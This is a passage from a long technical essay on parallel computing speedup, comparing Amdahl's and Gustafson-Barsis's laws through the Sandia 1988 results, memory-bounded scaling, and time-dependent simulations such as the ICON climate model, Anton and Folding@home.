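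He gave no data on what users do. A Sandia report with the same argument, *A performance model for massive parallelism*, states that the constant run time is an assumption. Bell and colleagues think people run bigger problems on bigger machines mostly because more processors bring more memory, and less because of the time the job takes. The Sandia runs fit this explanation better, because the team filled each processor's memory and kept the number of time steps the same.

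That choice matters because a finer grid needs shorter time steps. The enlarged wave job had a grid 32 times as fine in each direction, so each step covered 1/32 as much physical time. The 12,824-second run therefore followed the wave for only 1/32 as long as the small run had. To follow it for the same physical time, the machine would have needed nearly five days instead of three and a half hours. The beam program has a similar problem, because a finer grid takes more iterations to converge. Its largest job would have taken more than a week, and the team never ran it to the end.

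Someone who had only three and a half hours would have to use a coarser grid. The work rises with the cube of the grid's fineness, so 1,024 times the computing power allows a grid about ten times as fine, rather than 32 times. Each processor would then hold a patch of roughly 60 by 60 points instead of 192 by 192. The speedup would barely fall and would stay above 1,000. Even with patches of 48 by 48, the full machine ran the wave program at 112 million operations per second, compared with 113 million with the largest patches.

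In his column that year, Denning distinguished the amount of work from the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a problem twice as large needs four times as many processors. He thought a better algorithm could therefore be worth more than a larger machine.

In the timings, the overhead of running in parallel grew far more slowly than the job. In the wave program, spreading the job over 4 processors added 26 seconds to the run, and spreading a job 256 times larger over 1,024 processors added 44 seconds. In the fluid program, the added time rose from 51 seconds to 1,123, a factor of 22, but it was still only 1% of the run.

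Input and output are harder to judge because the team chose how much to include. It included enough to show the user the calculation's progress and final state, and the wave program sent the display coarse brightness values instead of exact numbers. Gustafson and his colleagues acknowledge that a user can demand almost unlimited output from a simulation. A user who wanted to keep every point of the enlarged grid at every step would have 1,024 times as much data to store, so whether this part of the job stays small depends on how much output the user wants.

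### The one-processor run that nobody made

The fixed-size speedups compare two actual runs, but for the scaled speedups, the single-processor run never took place. The enlarged wave job needed 340 megabytes for its data, more than 600 times the memory of one processor. Even with enough memory, one processor would have taken five months to run it. The fluid job would have taken 3.6 years and the beam job about 20 years.

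The team estimated the missing single-processor run from measurements of the parallel one. It measured how long each of the 1,024 processors spent sending messages, waiting or doing work that a lone processor would not need to do. If this time averages 40 seconds in a 10,000-second run, the processors are 99.6% efficient, and the speedup is 99.6% of 1,024, or 1,020. Dividing the full machine's rate of arithmetic by that of one processor working on one patch gives about the same speedup. Both methods assume a hypothetical processor that is as fast as a real one and can access half a gigabyte of memory as quickly as a real one accessed its 512 kilobytes.

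Dongarra and colleagues report that the team had found the model's predictions correct to within a few percent. The assumption about memory also seems to favor the single processor. A real one would have had to keep most of the grid on disk, which would have made it slower and the speedup higher.

The method of calculation is more open to doubt. Karp's definition of speedup compares the parallel program with the best sequential one, and the best method for a processor with 512 kilobytes may not be the best for one with half a gigabyte. The wave program uses the same method in its sequential and parallel versions. But the judges remark that people often used the beam program's method when they lacked the memory for somewhat more efficient ones. The imaginary processor would have had plenty of memory, so another method might have been faster, which would make the figure of 1,019 too high.

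None of this affects the prizes, because the team won them for speedups on the fixed-size jobs. The judges treated those speedups as a lower bound on what the machine could do, since the problems were small for it. They thought the enlarged jobs were closer to how people used such machines in production.

### Where the result would and would not extend

Newspapers reported the award as a breakthrough that had disproved a basic law of computing. Denning disagreed, writing that researchers had not regarded the doubts of 1967 as binding twenty years later and that many of them were already close to similar results. The three judges seem to have been less confident, since they had expected speedups of 50 or less. In Denning's view, the Sandia group had refuted a piece of folklore, the belief that large speedups would be hard to achieve in practice.

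He used a small model to show why grid problems suit this approach. Let A be the time one processor needs to update a full patch, and b the time it needs to exchange edges with its neighbours. If a job of one patch is divided among N processors, each step takes A/N + b. The speedup is therefore A/(A/N + b), which can never exceed A/b. If every processor has a full patch, each step takes A + b, while one processor would need N × A for the whole grid. The speedup is then N/(1 + b/A). If A/b is 200, the fixed job can never run more than 200 times as fast, but the scaled speedup is N/1.005, or 1,019 on 1,024 processors. A program that only just fails Karp's test can therefore run at over 99% efficiency on an enlarged job.

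The model works only if b stays the same as the machine grows. It stays the same on a grid because each patch has four neighbours however many patches there are. Denning warned that a program may not scale if distant processors have to exchange data, because the longest route through a hypercube grows with the logarithm of the number of processors. He left out the loading time, which also grows logarithmically.

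The model also needs every processor to have the same amount of work, known in advance. The Sandia team could divide its grids evenly before the run and didn't have to redistribute them afterwards. The fluid program did the same calculations in calm regions as in turbulent ones, so no processor fell behind.

Denning asked whether the results would extend to all problems in science and engineering, and answered "clearly no". His counterexample was a program that finds objects in a picture. In the first phase, each processor looks for outlines in its own piece of the picture, and all of them are busy. In the second, the program joins outlines across the pieces to form larger shapes, and a processor whose piece was mostly empty has little to do. Nobody can divide this work evenly beforehand, because it depends on what is in the picture, so the machine has to reassign work while the program runs.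 The Sandia programs never had to do this.

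## Whether the two laws contradict each other

The two formulas are the same equation with the serial fraction defined differently, so they always give the same speedup for the same run. Newspapers nevertheless took the Sandia result as a disproof of Amdahl's law. The disagreement is over how jobs grow on larger machines, which neither formula can determine.

### One identity, two fractions

Serial work takes as long on many processors as on one, but the parallel run is shorter, so serial work is a larger share of its time.

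In Barsis's derivation, a job that takes one unit of time on N processors would take s′ + N(1 − s′) on one processor. The one-processor serial fraction is the serial time divided by this total:

s = s′ / (s′ + N(1 − s′))

The rest of the one-processor run is parallel work, so 1 − s is N(1 − s′) divided by the same total. The denominator in Amdahl's formula, s + (1 − s)/N, is then s′ + (1 − s′) divided by the total, which simplifies to 1 divided by the total. The speedup is the reciprocal of this denominator, so it equals the total, s′ + N(1 − s′), which is Gustafson-Barsis's formula.

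Conversely, s′ equals s multiplied by the speedup. If a job runs 50 times as fast, its serial work takes up 50 times as large a share of the running time.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, works through an example with ten processors. A parallel run lasts 10 seconds, 6 of them serial, so s′ is 0.6. Gustafson-Barsis's formula gives a speedup of 10 − 9 × 0.6, or 4.6. Putting 0.6 into Amdahl's formula gives 1.6, which is wrong because Amdahl's s is the serial fraction of the running time on one processor. One processor would need 6 seconds for the serial work and 40 for the parallel work, so s is 6/46, or about 0.13. With that fraction, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

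Gustafson quoted serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8% for the Sandia programs. The same conversion turns these into 0.0004 to 0.0008%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of 1,020 to 1,016.

In May 1988, the month Gustafson's note appeared, Denning described Sandia's fixed-size and scaled speedups as consequences of Amdahl's law. He wrote that they rest on different assumptions about how problem size relates to the number of processors. Karbowski (2008), in *Amdahl's and Gustafson-Barsis laws revisited*, derives Gustafson-Barsis's formula from Amdahl's in a few lines and says it is a mistake to think that one refutes the other. Lu keeps Amdahl's formula and lets the parallel fraction change with N, which amounts to the same conversion.

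The two fractions behave differently as a machine grows. The left half of this table shows a single job with s = 1%. In the right half, the job grows just enough to keep s′ at 1%.

| Processors | Same job: s′ | Speedup | Growing job: s | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2% | 9.2 | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 0.01% | 99 |
| 1,024 | 91% | 91 | 0.001% | 1,014 |

Shi warns that Gustafson-Barsis's formula can create the illusion that adding processors is always worthwhile, because it looks linear in N even though s′ also depends on N. Suppose someone measures an s′ of 9.2% on ten processors and uses the formula to predict the speedup on 1,024. The formula gives 930, but the true speedup is 91 if the job stays the same.

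### Two ways to average a speed

Both formulas give an average speed. When ten people prepared the club's 300 invitations, the job ran at speed 1 while one person wrote or drove, and at speed 10 while everybody filled envelopes. One sixth of the work was done at speed 1 and five sixths at speed 10, so the average over the work is 1/((1/6)/1 + (5/6)/10), or 4. Of the 90 minutes, 60 were spent at speed 1 and 30 at speed 10, so the average over the time is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 10, also 4.

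Amdahl's formula is a *harmonic mean* of the speeds 1 and N, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The weights are shares of the one-processor time, which are also shares of the work. Gustafson-Barsis's formula is an arithmetic mean of the same two speeds, weighted by shares of the parallel running time.

The same fraction gives very different results in the two averages. A driver who covers half the distance at 20 miles per hour and half at 80 averages 32, while one who spends half the time at each speed averages 50. These are different journeys, just as a job with 0.4% serial work is different from a parallel run that spends 0.4% of its time on serial work.

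This also explains why Gustafson's graphs of the two formulas have such different slopes. For 1,024 processors, his plot of Amdahl's formula falls steeply near s = 0, with a slope of about −N², while Barsis's formula is a straight line with a slope of only 1 − N. Gustafson concluded that efficient parallel performance was much easier to achieve than Amdahl's argument implied. But the horizontal axes are in different units. Near zero, s is about s′/N, so an s′ of 1% corresponds to an s of only about 0.001%. Either one lowers the speedup from 1,024 to about 1,014, so the gentler slope by itself doesn't make parallel performance any easier to achieve.

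### Shi's charge against Gustafson

Shi accuses Gustafson of confusing the two fractions and so claiming an exception to Amdahl's law that didn't exist. Gustafson's note supports the charge. In it, he defines s as time on a serial processor, gives Amdahl's formula, and then reports s = 0.4 to 0.8% for the Sandia programs. He then asks how they could have achieved their speedups when Amdahl's argument "would predict otherwise". With the value of s that fits his definition, Amdahl's formula predicts those speedups almost exactly.

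The confusion does not affect Barsis's formula, because later in the note Gustafson introduces s′ and p′ for times on the parallel machine and derives the formula correctly from them.

*Re-evaluating scaling methods for distributed parallel systems* (2020) also calls Gustafson's law a misinterpretation of the fraction. It adds that the law assumes N processors working together are as efficient as one working alone. That is a fair criticism of the law as a forecast, but Amdahl's formula makes the same assumption about parallel work.

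Gustafson's main point still holds, because it was about what happens to s when a job grows. Shi accepts that s can be very close to zero in many practical programs, which makes Amdahl's formula a poor argument against large parallel machines. He treats the Sandia programs as examples, but their s was that small only on the enlarged jobs. On the fixed-size jobs, the measured speedups implied an s of 0.06 to 0.1%. On the enlarged jobs, s was more than a hundred times smaller. (Both sets of figures count every loss as serial work.) Gustafson reported that the parallel part of each program had grown by a factor of just under 1,024, while the serial part had hardly grown at all. Amdahl's formula gives the right speedup at either size, but it doesn't predict how s will change as the job grows.

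Shi's second complaint is that both laws require the parallel program to perform the same total number of steps as the one-processor program, although some methods do less work when split up. His example is a simple sorting method whose work grows with the square of the length of the list.

Suppose one processor needs a million comparisons to sort 1,000 names. If ten processors sort 100 names each, they need 10,000 comparisons apiece, and merging the ten sorted lists takes about 9,000 more. The job appears to run 53 times as fast on ten processors. But a single processor could also sort ten short lists and merge them, in about 109,000 comparisons. Ten processors are 5.7 times as fast as one processor using this method.

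*Speedup and efficiency of computational parallelization* (Schryen, 2022) gives a similar case from optimization. A branch-and-bound search abandons any group of options that cannot beat the best solution found so far. Several processors searching at once may find a good solution early, which lets them skip options that a single processor would have examined.

Shi recommends reporting serial and parallel times instead of percentages. A serial percentage based on a program's running time includes time spent on communication, waiting and slow memory. A percentage based on instruction counts leaves these out, so the predicted speedup may never match the measured one. Reporting "six seconds of serial work and 40 of parallel work" is less likely to cause confusion because the description applies to any number of processors.

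### How the work grows

A more general formula makes the assumptions about growth explicit. Start with a job that takes one unit of time on one processor, with a share s of serial work and a share p = 1 − s of parallel work. On a larger machine, the serial work becomes h times as large and the parallel work g times as large. One processor would need sh + pg for the new job, and N processors need sh + pg/N, so

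speedup = (sh + pg) / (sh + pg/N)

If neither part grows, h and g are both 1 and the result is Amdahl's formula. If the parallel work grows N times and the serial work stays the same, h is 1 and g is N. The run on N processors then takes time s + p = 1, the same as the original job on one processor, so the speedup is s + pN, which is Gustafson-Barsis's formula.

If the original one-processor run and the enlarged parallel run have the same serial time and the same total time, their serial fractions are equal. Many accounts therefore use one letter for the serial fraction in both laws. But the letter refers to two different jobs, and the enlarged job would have a much smaller serial fraction if it ran on one processor.

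Schryen derives these laws and several others from a formula of this kind that also has terms for overhead and for work that does not divide evenly. The table below applies the simple version to a job that takes 100 hours on one processor, including one hour of serial work, when the user moves it to 100 processors.

| Growth of serial work (h) | Growth of parallel work (g) | Running time | Speedup |
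|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (Amdahl) | 2 hours | 50.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.9 hours | 90.9 |
| 1 | 100 (Gustafson-Barsis) | 100 hours | 99.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 991 hours | 99.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 199 hours | 50.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 110 hours | 9.9 |

In the second row, an intermediate case, the parallel work grows with the square root of N. Schryen traces this case to Juurlink and Meenderinck (2012), in *Amdahl's law for predicting the future of multicores considered harmful*. The user takes part of the gain as a larger job and part as a shorter wait. The parallel work grows tenfold, and the running time falls from 100 hours to 10.9, which is over five times as long as the unchanged job would take on the same machine. As *Integrating Amdahl-like Laws and Divisible Load Theory* (2019) notes, if the parallel work grows, but less than in proportion to N, the speedup is between Amdahl's and Gustafson's.

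In this intermediate case, the speedup has no ceiling, but efficiency falls as processors are added. With 10,000 processors, the parallel work grows 100 times, the run takes 2 hours and the speedup is 4,975, about half of what perfect division of the work would give. With a million processors, the speedup is about 90,000, or 9% of the ideal. The running time approaches the one hour of serial work, and most processors are idle for most of that hour.

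Amdahl's ceiling applies again in full when the serial work grows as fast as the parallel work. Dividing the top and bottom of the general formula by h shows that the speedup depends only on the ratio g/h. If g and h are equal, they cancel and leave Amdahl's formula, however large the job. In the table, multiplying both parts by 100 leaves the speedup at 50.3 and lengthens the run from 2 hours to 199. The same would happen if the club sent 3,000 invitations in ten batches, each with its own letter and drive, and one person had to do all the writing and driving. Ten people would need 900 minutes and one person 3,600, a speedup of 4, the same as for 300 invitations.

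Schryen works out what happens on very large machines if the serial work grows as N to the power a and the parallel work as N to the power b:

- If a and b are equal, the speedup has a fixed ceiling.
- If the serial work grows faster, the speedup falls towards 1.
- If the parallel work grows faster but b − a is less than 1, the speedup rises as N to the power b − a.
- If b − a is 1 or more, the speedup rises in proportion to N.

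Growing serial work therefore does not reduce the speedup if the parallel work grows sufficiently faster. Karbowski gives the example of a program whose serial work doubles and parallel work quadruples each time the problem doubles in size. On any fixed number of processors N, its speedup approaches N as the problem grows.

Under Karbowski's rule, a limit on waiting time still caps the speedup. For the 100-hour job, the rule means that a problem n times as large has n hours of serial work and 99n² hours of parallel work. If the user has 100 processors and will wait no longer than 100 hours, n can reach about 9.6, for a speedup of 91. Even with unlimited processors, n cannot exceed 100, because the serial work alone would then fill the 100 hours. The speedup therefore cannot exceed 9,901, compared with a ceiling of 100 for the original job. A user with a fixed time limit avoids such a ceiling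 only if the serial work stops growing.

Amdahl and Gustafson therefore disagree mainly about the size of h. Amdahl's housekeeping figures suggest that h kept pace with g, while Gustafson's loading and start-up times put h near 1. Both could be right about the programs they had in mind. Schryen notes that published speedup models rarely include any growth in serial work, so most either put h near 1, as Gustafson did, or assume that the job doesn't grow, as Amdahl's formula does.

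### Growth limited by memory

Gustafson's formula also assumes that the parallel work grows exactly N times. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, considered machines on which each new processor brings its own memory and users enlarge the problem until it fills all of it. The serial work stays the same in their simplest version, so h is 1. The parallel work grows by whatever amount the extra memory allows:

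speedup = (s + pg) / (s + pg/N)

Sun and Ni's law includes both laws as special cases. It uses a factor g, the amount by which the work grows when N processors provide N times the memory. Setting g = 1 gives Amdahl's law, and setting g = N gives Gustafson-Barsis's. In many programs g is larger than N, because the work grows faster than the data.

The main example is multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers). If each has n rows and n columns, the program stores about 3n² numbers (the two matrices and the result) and performs about 2n³ operations. With N times the memory, n can grow by a factor of the square root of N. The work then grows by a factor of N to the power 1.5, and if N processors share it, the running time grows by a factor of roughly the square root of N.

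Sun and Lu give a numerical example in *The Memory-Bounded Speedup Model and Its Impacts in Computing*. With s = 10% and 16 processors, the parallel work grows 64-fold and the speedup is (0.1 + 0.9 × 64)/(0.1 + 0.9 × 4), or 15.6. Amdahl's formula gives 6.4 for the unchanged job, and Gustafson-Barsis's gives 14.5 for a job that takes as long as the original. The denominator is 3.7, so the job with the highest speedup takes 3.7 times as long as the original did on one processor.

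The growth also depends on how the program arranges its data. Sun and Ni show that one multiplication program can follow three different laws:

- If messages cost nothing, the processors can share all the data, and the work grows by N to the power 1.5.
- If messages are very expensive, each processor can keep its own copy of the first matrix to avoid them. It then needs room only for that copy and for its slices of the second matrix and the result. If the first matrix keeps its size and the second simply becomes wider, the work grows N times, as in Gustafson-Barsis's formula.
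- If each processor keeps a copy but the matrices must stay square, the copies grow too and soon take up nearly all the memory. However many processors there are, the work can never grow more than 5.2 times, and the ceiling returns. For s = 10%, it is 48 instead of the 10 that applies to the original job.

Even when there is enough memory, moving data in and out of it can take time that extra processors do not reduce. In *Scalable Computing in the Multicore Era*, Sun, Chen and Byna treat this time as the serial part of a job on a multicore chip. If fetching data takes 20% of the time on one core, a job of fixed size can run at most five times as fast. If the computation instead grows with the number of cores, the speedup on 1,024 cores is 819. They conclude that Amdahl's law does not prevent many-core chips from scaling well.

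This result assumes, as they state, that the fetching time stays the same while the computation grows a thousandfold. That seems too generous for matrix multiplication, where 1,024 times as many operations use about 100 times as much data. If the fetching time grew in proportion to the data, the speedup would be about 40 instead of 819, and the run would take 21 times as long as the original. So the growth of h greatly reduces the speedup here, even though h grows much more slowly than g.

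### Gustafson's correction of 1990

In 1990 Gustafson acknowledged that filling a larger machine's memory, as the Sandia team had done, is not the same as keeping the running time fixed. On 1,024 processors, the enlarged jobs would have taken about 32 times as long as the small ones to cover the same physical time or, for the beam program, to reach equally accurate answers. He wrote that the usual advice to make the problem larger might be so simplistic as to be a fallacy.

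*Scaled-memory scaling* enlarges a job until it fills the larger machine's memory, while fixed-time scaling enlarges it only until it takes as long as the original job took on the smaller machine. Both give the same job size if the work grows in proportion to the data, but otherwise the sizes can differ greatly.

When every unknown in a set of equations may depend on every other, the data grow with the square of the number of unknowns, and the work of solving the equations grows with the cube. With 64 times as many processors and 64 times the memory, a user can fit eight times as many unknowns, but the work grows 512 times, so the run takes about eight times as long. To keep the run time fixed, the user can have only four times as many unknowns. The work then grows 64 times but the data only 16 times, so each processor uses a quarter of its memory.

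Gustafson still recommended scaling the problem with memory for people whose problems are limited by storage. Sun and Ni's growth factor can be used to roughly identify them. If filling the memory makes the work grow less than N times, the user is likely to run out of memory before time, and if the work grows more than N times, time is likely to run out first.

Fixed-time scaling also has a limit, because each processor's share of the data keeps shrinking and cannot fall below a single number. Gustafson put this limit several orders of magnitude above the limit for a job of fixed size.

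One can also avoid the hypothetical one-processor run behind Sandia's scaled speedups by giving a single processor and a group of processors the same amount of time and comparing how much work they do. Gustafson and two collaborators at Ames Laboratory tried this with one-minute runs of a program that calculates how light spreads around the inside of a box. One processor could handle a problem with 112 equations, and four processors could handle one with 200. The rate of arithmetic rose by a factor of 4.16.

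Under either law, four processors cannot give a speedup of more than four. No part of the program achieved even a fourfold speedup. Setting up the equations went 3.9 times as fast and solving them 3.7 times, while the remaining steps became slower. But each processor did arithmetic about twice as fast when solving equations as when setting them up, and the program spent more of its minute solving them when the problem was larger. Both laws assume that a processor works at the same speed whatever the size of the job, but here its average speed was higher on the larger problem.

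## Molecular and weather simulation

Simulations that advance through time often violate Gustafson's assumption that serial work stays about constant as the problem grows, because each time step depends on the one before. A weather model with a finer grid needs more time steps, and a molecular simulation that covers ten times as long a period needs ten times as many. Extra processors can speed up the work within each step, but the steps still have to run in order.

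### Why a finer grid needs shorter steps

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each. At every time step, it updates a cell from its own values and those of its neighbours. Air moving at 100 metres per second crosses a 10-kilometre cell in 100 seconds. With a much longer step, the air would pass beyond the neighbouring cell, and the errors would grow until the results were useless. Because of this limit, known as the Courant-Friedrichs-Lewy condition, halving the width of the cells halves the longest usable step.

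*Performance Analysis of Speculative Parallel Adaptive Local Timestepping for Conservation Laws* (2022) describes how to save work on uneven grids by letting each region take its longest stable timestep. But the smallest cells still need just as many steps, so the critical path is no shorter.

Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions gives 8 times as many cells and twice as many time steps, which is 16 times the work. With 16 times as many processors, the calculation takes as long as before, but each processor has half as many cells and must finish each step in half the time.

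Messages between processors don't speed up to match. Halving the number of cells in a block reduces its surface by only about 37%, and the delay in starting a message doesn't shrink at all. Suppose that a processor with a million cells needs 100 milliseconds to update them and 1 millisecond to exchange messages, and that a forecast takes 36,000 steps. If the message time per step stays the same, refining the grid has this effect:

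| Grid spacing | Processors | Cells per processor | Steps | Calculation | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1× | 1,000,000 | 36,000 | 60 min | 0.6 min |
| 1/2 | 16× | 500,000 | 72,000 | 60 min | 1.2 min |
| 1/8 | 4,096× | 125,000 | 288,000 | 60 min | 4.8 min |
| 1/32 | 1 million× | 31,250 | 1.2 million | 60 min | 19 min |
| 1/128 | 268 million× | 7,813 | 4.6 million | 60 min | 77 min |

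By the last row, sending messages takes longer than the calculation. The speedup is still very large, at 44% of the ideal, but the forecast takes well over two hours. If the user will wait only an hour, no number of processors can handle a grid more than 100 times as fine as the original, because the messages alone would take up the whole hour.

Weather models often keep the same vertical layers and refine only the horizontal grid. Each halving of the horizontal spacing then needs 8 times as many processors, instead of the 16 times needed when the vertical spacing is halved too, but the number of cells per processor still halves. These models therefore reach the limit at the same horizontal spacing, but on a much smaller machine.

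### Worley's analysis

Patrick Worley analysed this problem in a 1990 paper, *The effect of time constraints on scaled speedup*. His 1991 paper, *Parallelizing Across Time When Solving Time-Dependent Partial Differential Equations*, summarises the finding that the standard methods for steady problems, such as the final distribution of heat in a metal plate, scale far better than those for problems that change over time.

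For a steady problem with one processor per grid point, the running time of a good method grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of points. Increasing the grid from a million points to a billion makes the run about 2.3 times as long. If the problem changes over time, the same increase makes a three-dimensional grid ten times as fine in each direction, so the run needs ten times as many time steps and takes at least ten times as long.

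Bill Jones of the University of Texas recalled a more extreme example from an earlier version of Worley's paper, in a Usenet discussion collected by Viles (1993), in *Scalability Summary (relatively long)*. The problem used a large machine well, but its running time grew with the number of processors. A job that took an hour on one processor would, once enlarged, take 512 days on 1,024. (Growth in strict proportion would give 43 days. Jones's figure includes a further factor of 12, which he does not explain.)

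Worley (1988), in *Information Requirements and the Implications for Parallel Computation*, proves that no method can avoid all of this growth for a broad class of linear equations. A more accurate answer needs more data, and because a processor can combine only two numbers at a time, even an unlimited number of processors needs about log₂ M rounds to combine M numbers. The running time must therefore grow as the permitted error shrinks. If the processors form a grid and each can reach only its neighbours, the data must also travel further, and for very small errors this takes longer than the arithmetic. Worley's *Limits on parallelism in the numerical solution of linear PDEs* concludes that enlarging such a problem usually lengthens the run, even when the machine works efficiently.

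The minimum number of operations that must run in sequence grows only logarithmically with the number of time steps, whereas in ordinary time-stepping it grows in proportion to the number of steps. At least for linear equations, most of the long sequence therefore comes from the method.

### A climate model with 1.25-kilometre cells

*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) measures these effects on ICON, a weather and climate model, using grids with spacings of 10 and 1.25 kilometres and the same vertical levels. The finer grid has about 64 times as many cells, and its atmosphere needs time steps of 10 seconds instead of 75, so a simulated day takes 8,640 steps instead of 1,152.

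They also ran the coarse grid with 10-second steps to separate the effects of grid size and step length. The model kept about 90% of its efficiency with 64 times as many cells on 64 times as many chips, so Gustafson's formula works well for a single step. But a simulated day on the finer grid needs 7.5 times as many steps, so it takes about eight times as long with the same number of cells per chip.

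Giving each chip fewer cells recovers some of this time. On 2,048 chips of the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, the 1.25-kilometre model ran at 32.7 simulated days per day. On 20,480 chips it ran at 145.7, about 4.5 times as fast on ten times the hardware. By Amdahl's formula, about 14% of the running time on 2,048 chips did not shrink, which would cap the model at about 240 simulated days per day. This 14% includes every kind of loss, as do the serial fractions that the Sandia team calculated. *The real challenges for climate and weather modelling* (Adamidis, Pfister and colleagues, 2025) gives the goal for ICON at about this resolution as one simulated year per day.

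One cause of the loss is that graphics chips need many cells to run at full capacity. The 10-kilometre model stopped gaining much speed near 512 chips, when each had about 10,800 columns of cells. The largest 1.25-kilometre run was close to that point, with about 16,400 columns per chip. Paul Fischer of the University of Illinois, quoted by Argonne National Laboratory, found that a fluid simulation would need about 17 trillion grid points to use a machine capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second effectively. He recommended making computers faster when each node has little work, because that shortens the run time.

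The ICON speeds come from runs of only three simulated hours, which took 74 seconds at the top speed. The speeds exclude start-up time, and the model wrote no output until the end. Klocke and colleagues argue that neither would matter much in a long simulation. But they warn that one part of the ocean calculation, in which all the processors must exchange data, could become a bottleneck on more chips.

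They also describe avoiding part of the loss on JUPITER by running six separate 30-year simulations side by side, covering two scenarios of future warming. At the speed they measured on 1,024 nodes, all six would finish in about half a year, although together they would need slightly more nodes than JUPITER has. Running them one after another on the whole machine, at its projected speed of 150 simulated days per day, would take 438 days, but the first would be ready after 73 days.

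### A millisecond in 500 billion steps

A molecular dynamics program calculates the forces on every atom in a molecule and its surroundings, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Each step has to be shorter than the fastest vibrations of the chemical bonds, so it usually covers about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Many proteins take about a millisecond to fold into their working shape. Simulating one millisecond takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps, and each step starts from the positions the previous one produced.

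A larger molecular system can use the same time step as a smaller one because its bonds vibrate at the same rates, whereas a finer weather grid needs shorter steps. Twice as many processors can therefore simulate twice as many atoms for the same simulated period in roughly the same computing time, as Gustafson's formula predicts. To simulate the original atoms for twice as long in that computing time, the processors would have to finish each step in half the time. That becomes impossible once each processor has only a few atoms and spends most of the step waiting for messages.

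### Anton: making each step faster

D. E. Shaw Research designed the Anton computers solely for molecular dynamics. Their chips have special circuits for calculating forces, and fast connections reduce the time the chips spend waiting for data. Shaw, Dror and colleagues described the first machine in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (2009). The machine made simulations of about a millisecond possible, roughly 100 times as long as earlier ones.

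C&EN's *Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle* (2010) reports that Anton could simulate a millisecond of motion for tens of thousands of atoms in 100 days, or about 17 microseconds of computing per simulation step. Other supercomputers of the time were 100 times slower, so they would have needed 27 years.

Shaw and Moraes (2021) report in *Anton 3* that the machine was about ten times as fast as Anton 2 and over 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer then available. In their subtitle, they promise 20 microseconds of simulated time "before lunch", which is ten billion steps. If that takes five hours, each step takes 1.8 microseconds of real time.

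Anton still carries out every step in order. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center offers biomedical researchers free time on an Anton 3, which can simulate systems of several million atoms at microseconds per day, according to *NOW OPEN* (Madrid, 2025). At five microseconds a day, simulating a millisecond would take 200 days.

### Folding@home: many short runs

Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000, sends simulations to volunteers' computers over the internet. These computers can't exchange data fast enough to split the work of a single time step, so each simulates its own copy of the molecule for a short period. Researchers then combine the runs with a *Markov state model*.

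Researchers first sort the molecule's shapes into groups, called states, and choose an interval, called the lag time. They then count how often a molecule in one state has moved to each of the others one lag time later. These counts give a table of probabilities, T. Raising T to the nth power gives the probabilities after n lag times, so researchers can use simulation runs of a few microseconds to predict changes that take milliseconds.

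Suppose a protein has only two states, unfolded and folded, and takes a millisecond to fold on average. In any microsecond, an unfolded copy has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of folding. If 10,000 computers each simulate an unfolded copy for one microsecond, about ten copies will fold, which is enough to estimate the folding time to within about a third. Each run takes 5 × 10⁸ steps, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ for a one-millisecond simulation. At 1.7 milliseconds of computing per step, the speed of Anton's competitors in 2010, each run takes 10 days instead of 27 years.

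In *Molecular Simulation of ab Initio Protein Folding for a Millisecond Folder NTL9(1−39)*, Voelz, Bowman and colleagues (2010) applied this approach to a small protein that folds in about 1.5 milliseconds. Their runs on Folding@home lasted at most about 40 microseconds, and the protein folded in only a few of them. Their estimated folding rate agreed well with the laboratory value, and their model of 2,000 states showed several routes to the folded shape. They also simplified the problem by treating the surrounding water as a uniform medium instead of simulating its molecules.

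Unlike Anton, the method does not produce a continuous record of one molecule. A Markov state model gives the probabilities of different routes even if no single copy followed any of them from start to finish. It also omits any detail finer than the states or faster than the lag time.

The probabilities are valid only if a molecule's next state depends on its present state alone. This is approximately true if the molecule moves around within a state much faster than it leaves, and if the lag time is long enough that where it entered the state no longer affects where it goes next. Researchers can test this by rebuilding the model with a longer lag time. If the predicted folding time changes, the original lag was too short or the states were badly chosen.

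A millisecond simulation of BPTI, a small folded protein, run on Anton and published in *Science* in 2010, provides some direct evidence for this condition. The protein moved among a few distinct shapes over 1,000 times more slowly than it settled within each one. A protein without such a difference in speed would need longer runs or more carefully chosen states.

Even then, if none of the short runs reaches an important intermediate shape, the model will leave it out, and a longer lag time won't reveal the omission. Researchers often start new runs from rarely visited states, but this adds back some serial work because they have to finish one round before they know where to start the next.

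### Replacing the chain of steps

Gustafson's assumption that the serial part does not grow with the problem fails in both fields, though he may well be right that users keep the waiting time fixed. When a weather model halves its grid spacing in three dimensions, its parallel work grows 16-fold and the number of steps it must run in sequence doubles. When a molecular simulation covers ten times as long a period, both grow tenfold, so Amdahl's limit on speedup does not change.

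For some equations, a different method can shorten the chain of steps and still produce a continuous record. Suppose each step multiplies a number x by 3 and adds 2. Two steps together multiply x by 9 and add 8, and a processor can work out this combined rule without the value of x. With 1,024 steps, 512 processors can combine the steps in pairs at the same time, then combine the pairs, and so on. After ten rounds, one rule covers the whole period, and about ten more rounds fill in the values in between.

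Worley used this technique, called cyclic reduction, in a method for problems such as the spread of heat. For the simplest kind of step, it takes five or seven operations, compared with three for ordinary time-stepping, but its running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. He tested the method by counting operations on a heat problem and did not report timings on a parallel machine.

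The shortcut works only if the equations are linear, so that the rule for a step is the same whatever the value of x. In a weather model, the wind carries heat and moisture and also changes the wind itself, so the rule for a step depends on the state it starts from. Worley suggested that his method could handle nonlinear problems by solving a series of linear approximations. Weather is particularly hard because small errors in an early approximation can grow large later in the run.

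Markov state models restore Gustafson's assumption more directly, because more processors can carry out more short runs while the length of each run stays the same. The runs still can't be shorter than the lag time, so a critical path remains, but its length depends on how long the molecule's earlier motion affects its later motion rather than on how long the molecule takes to fold.

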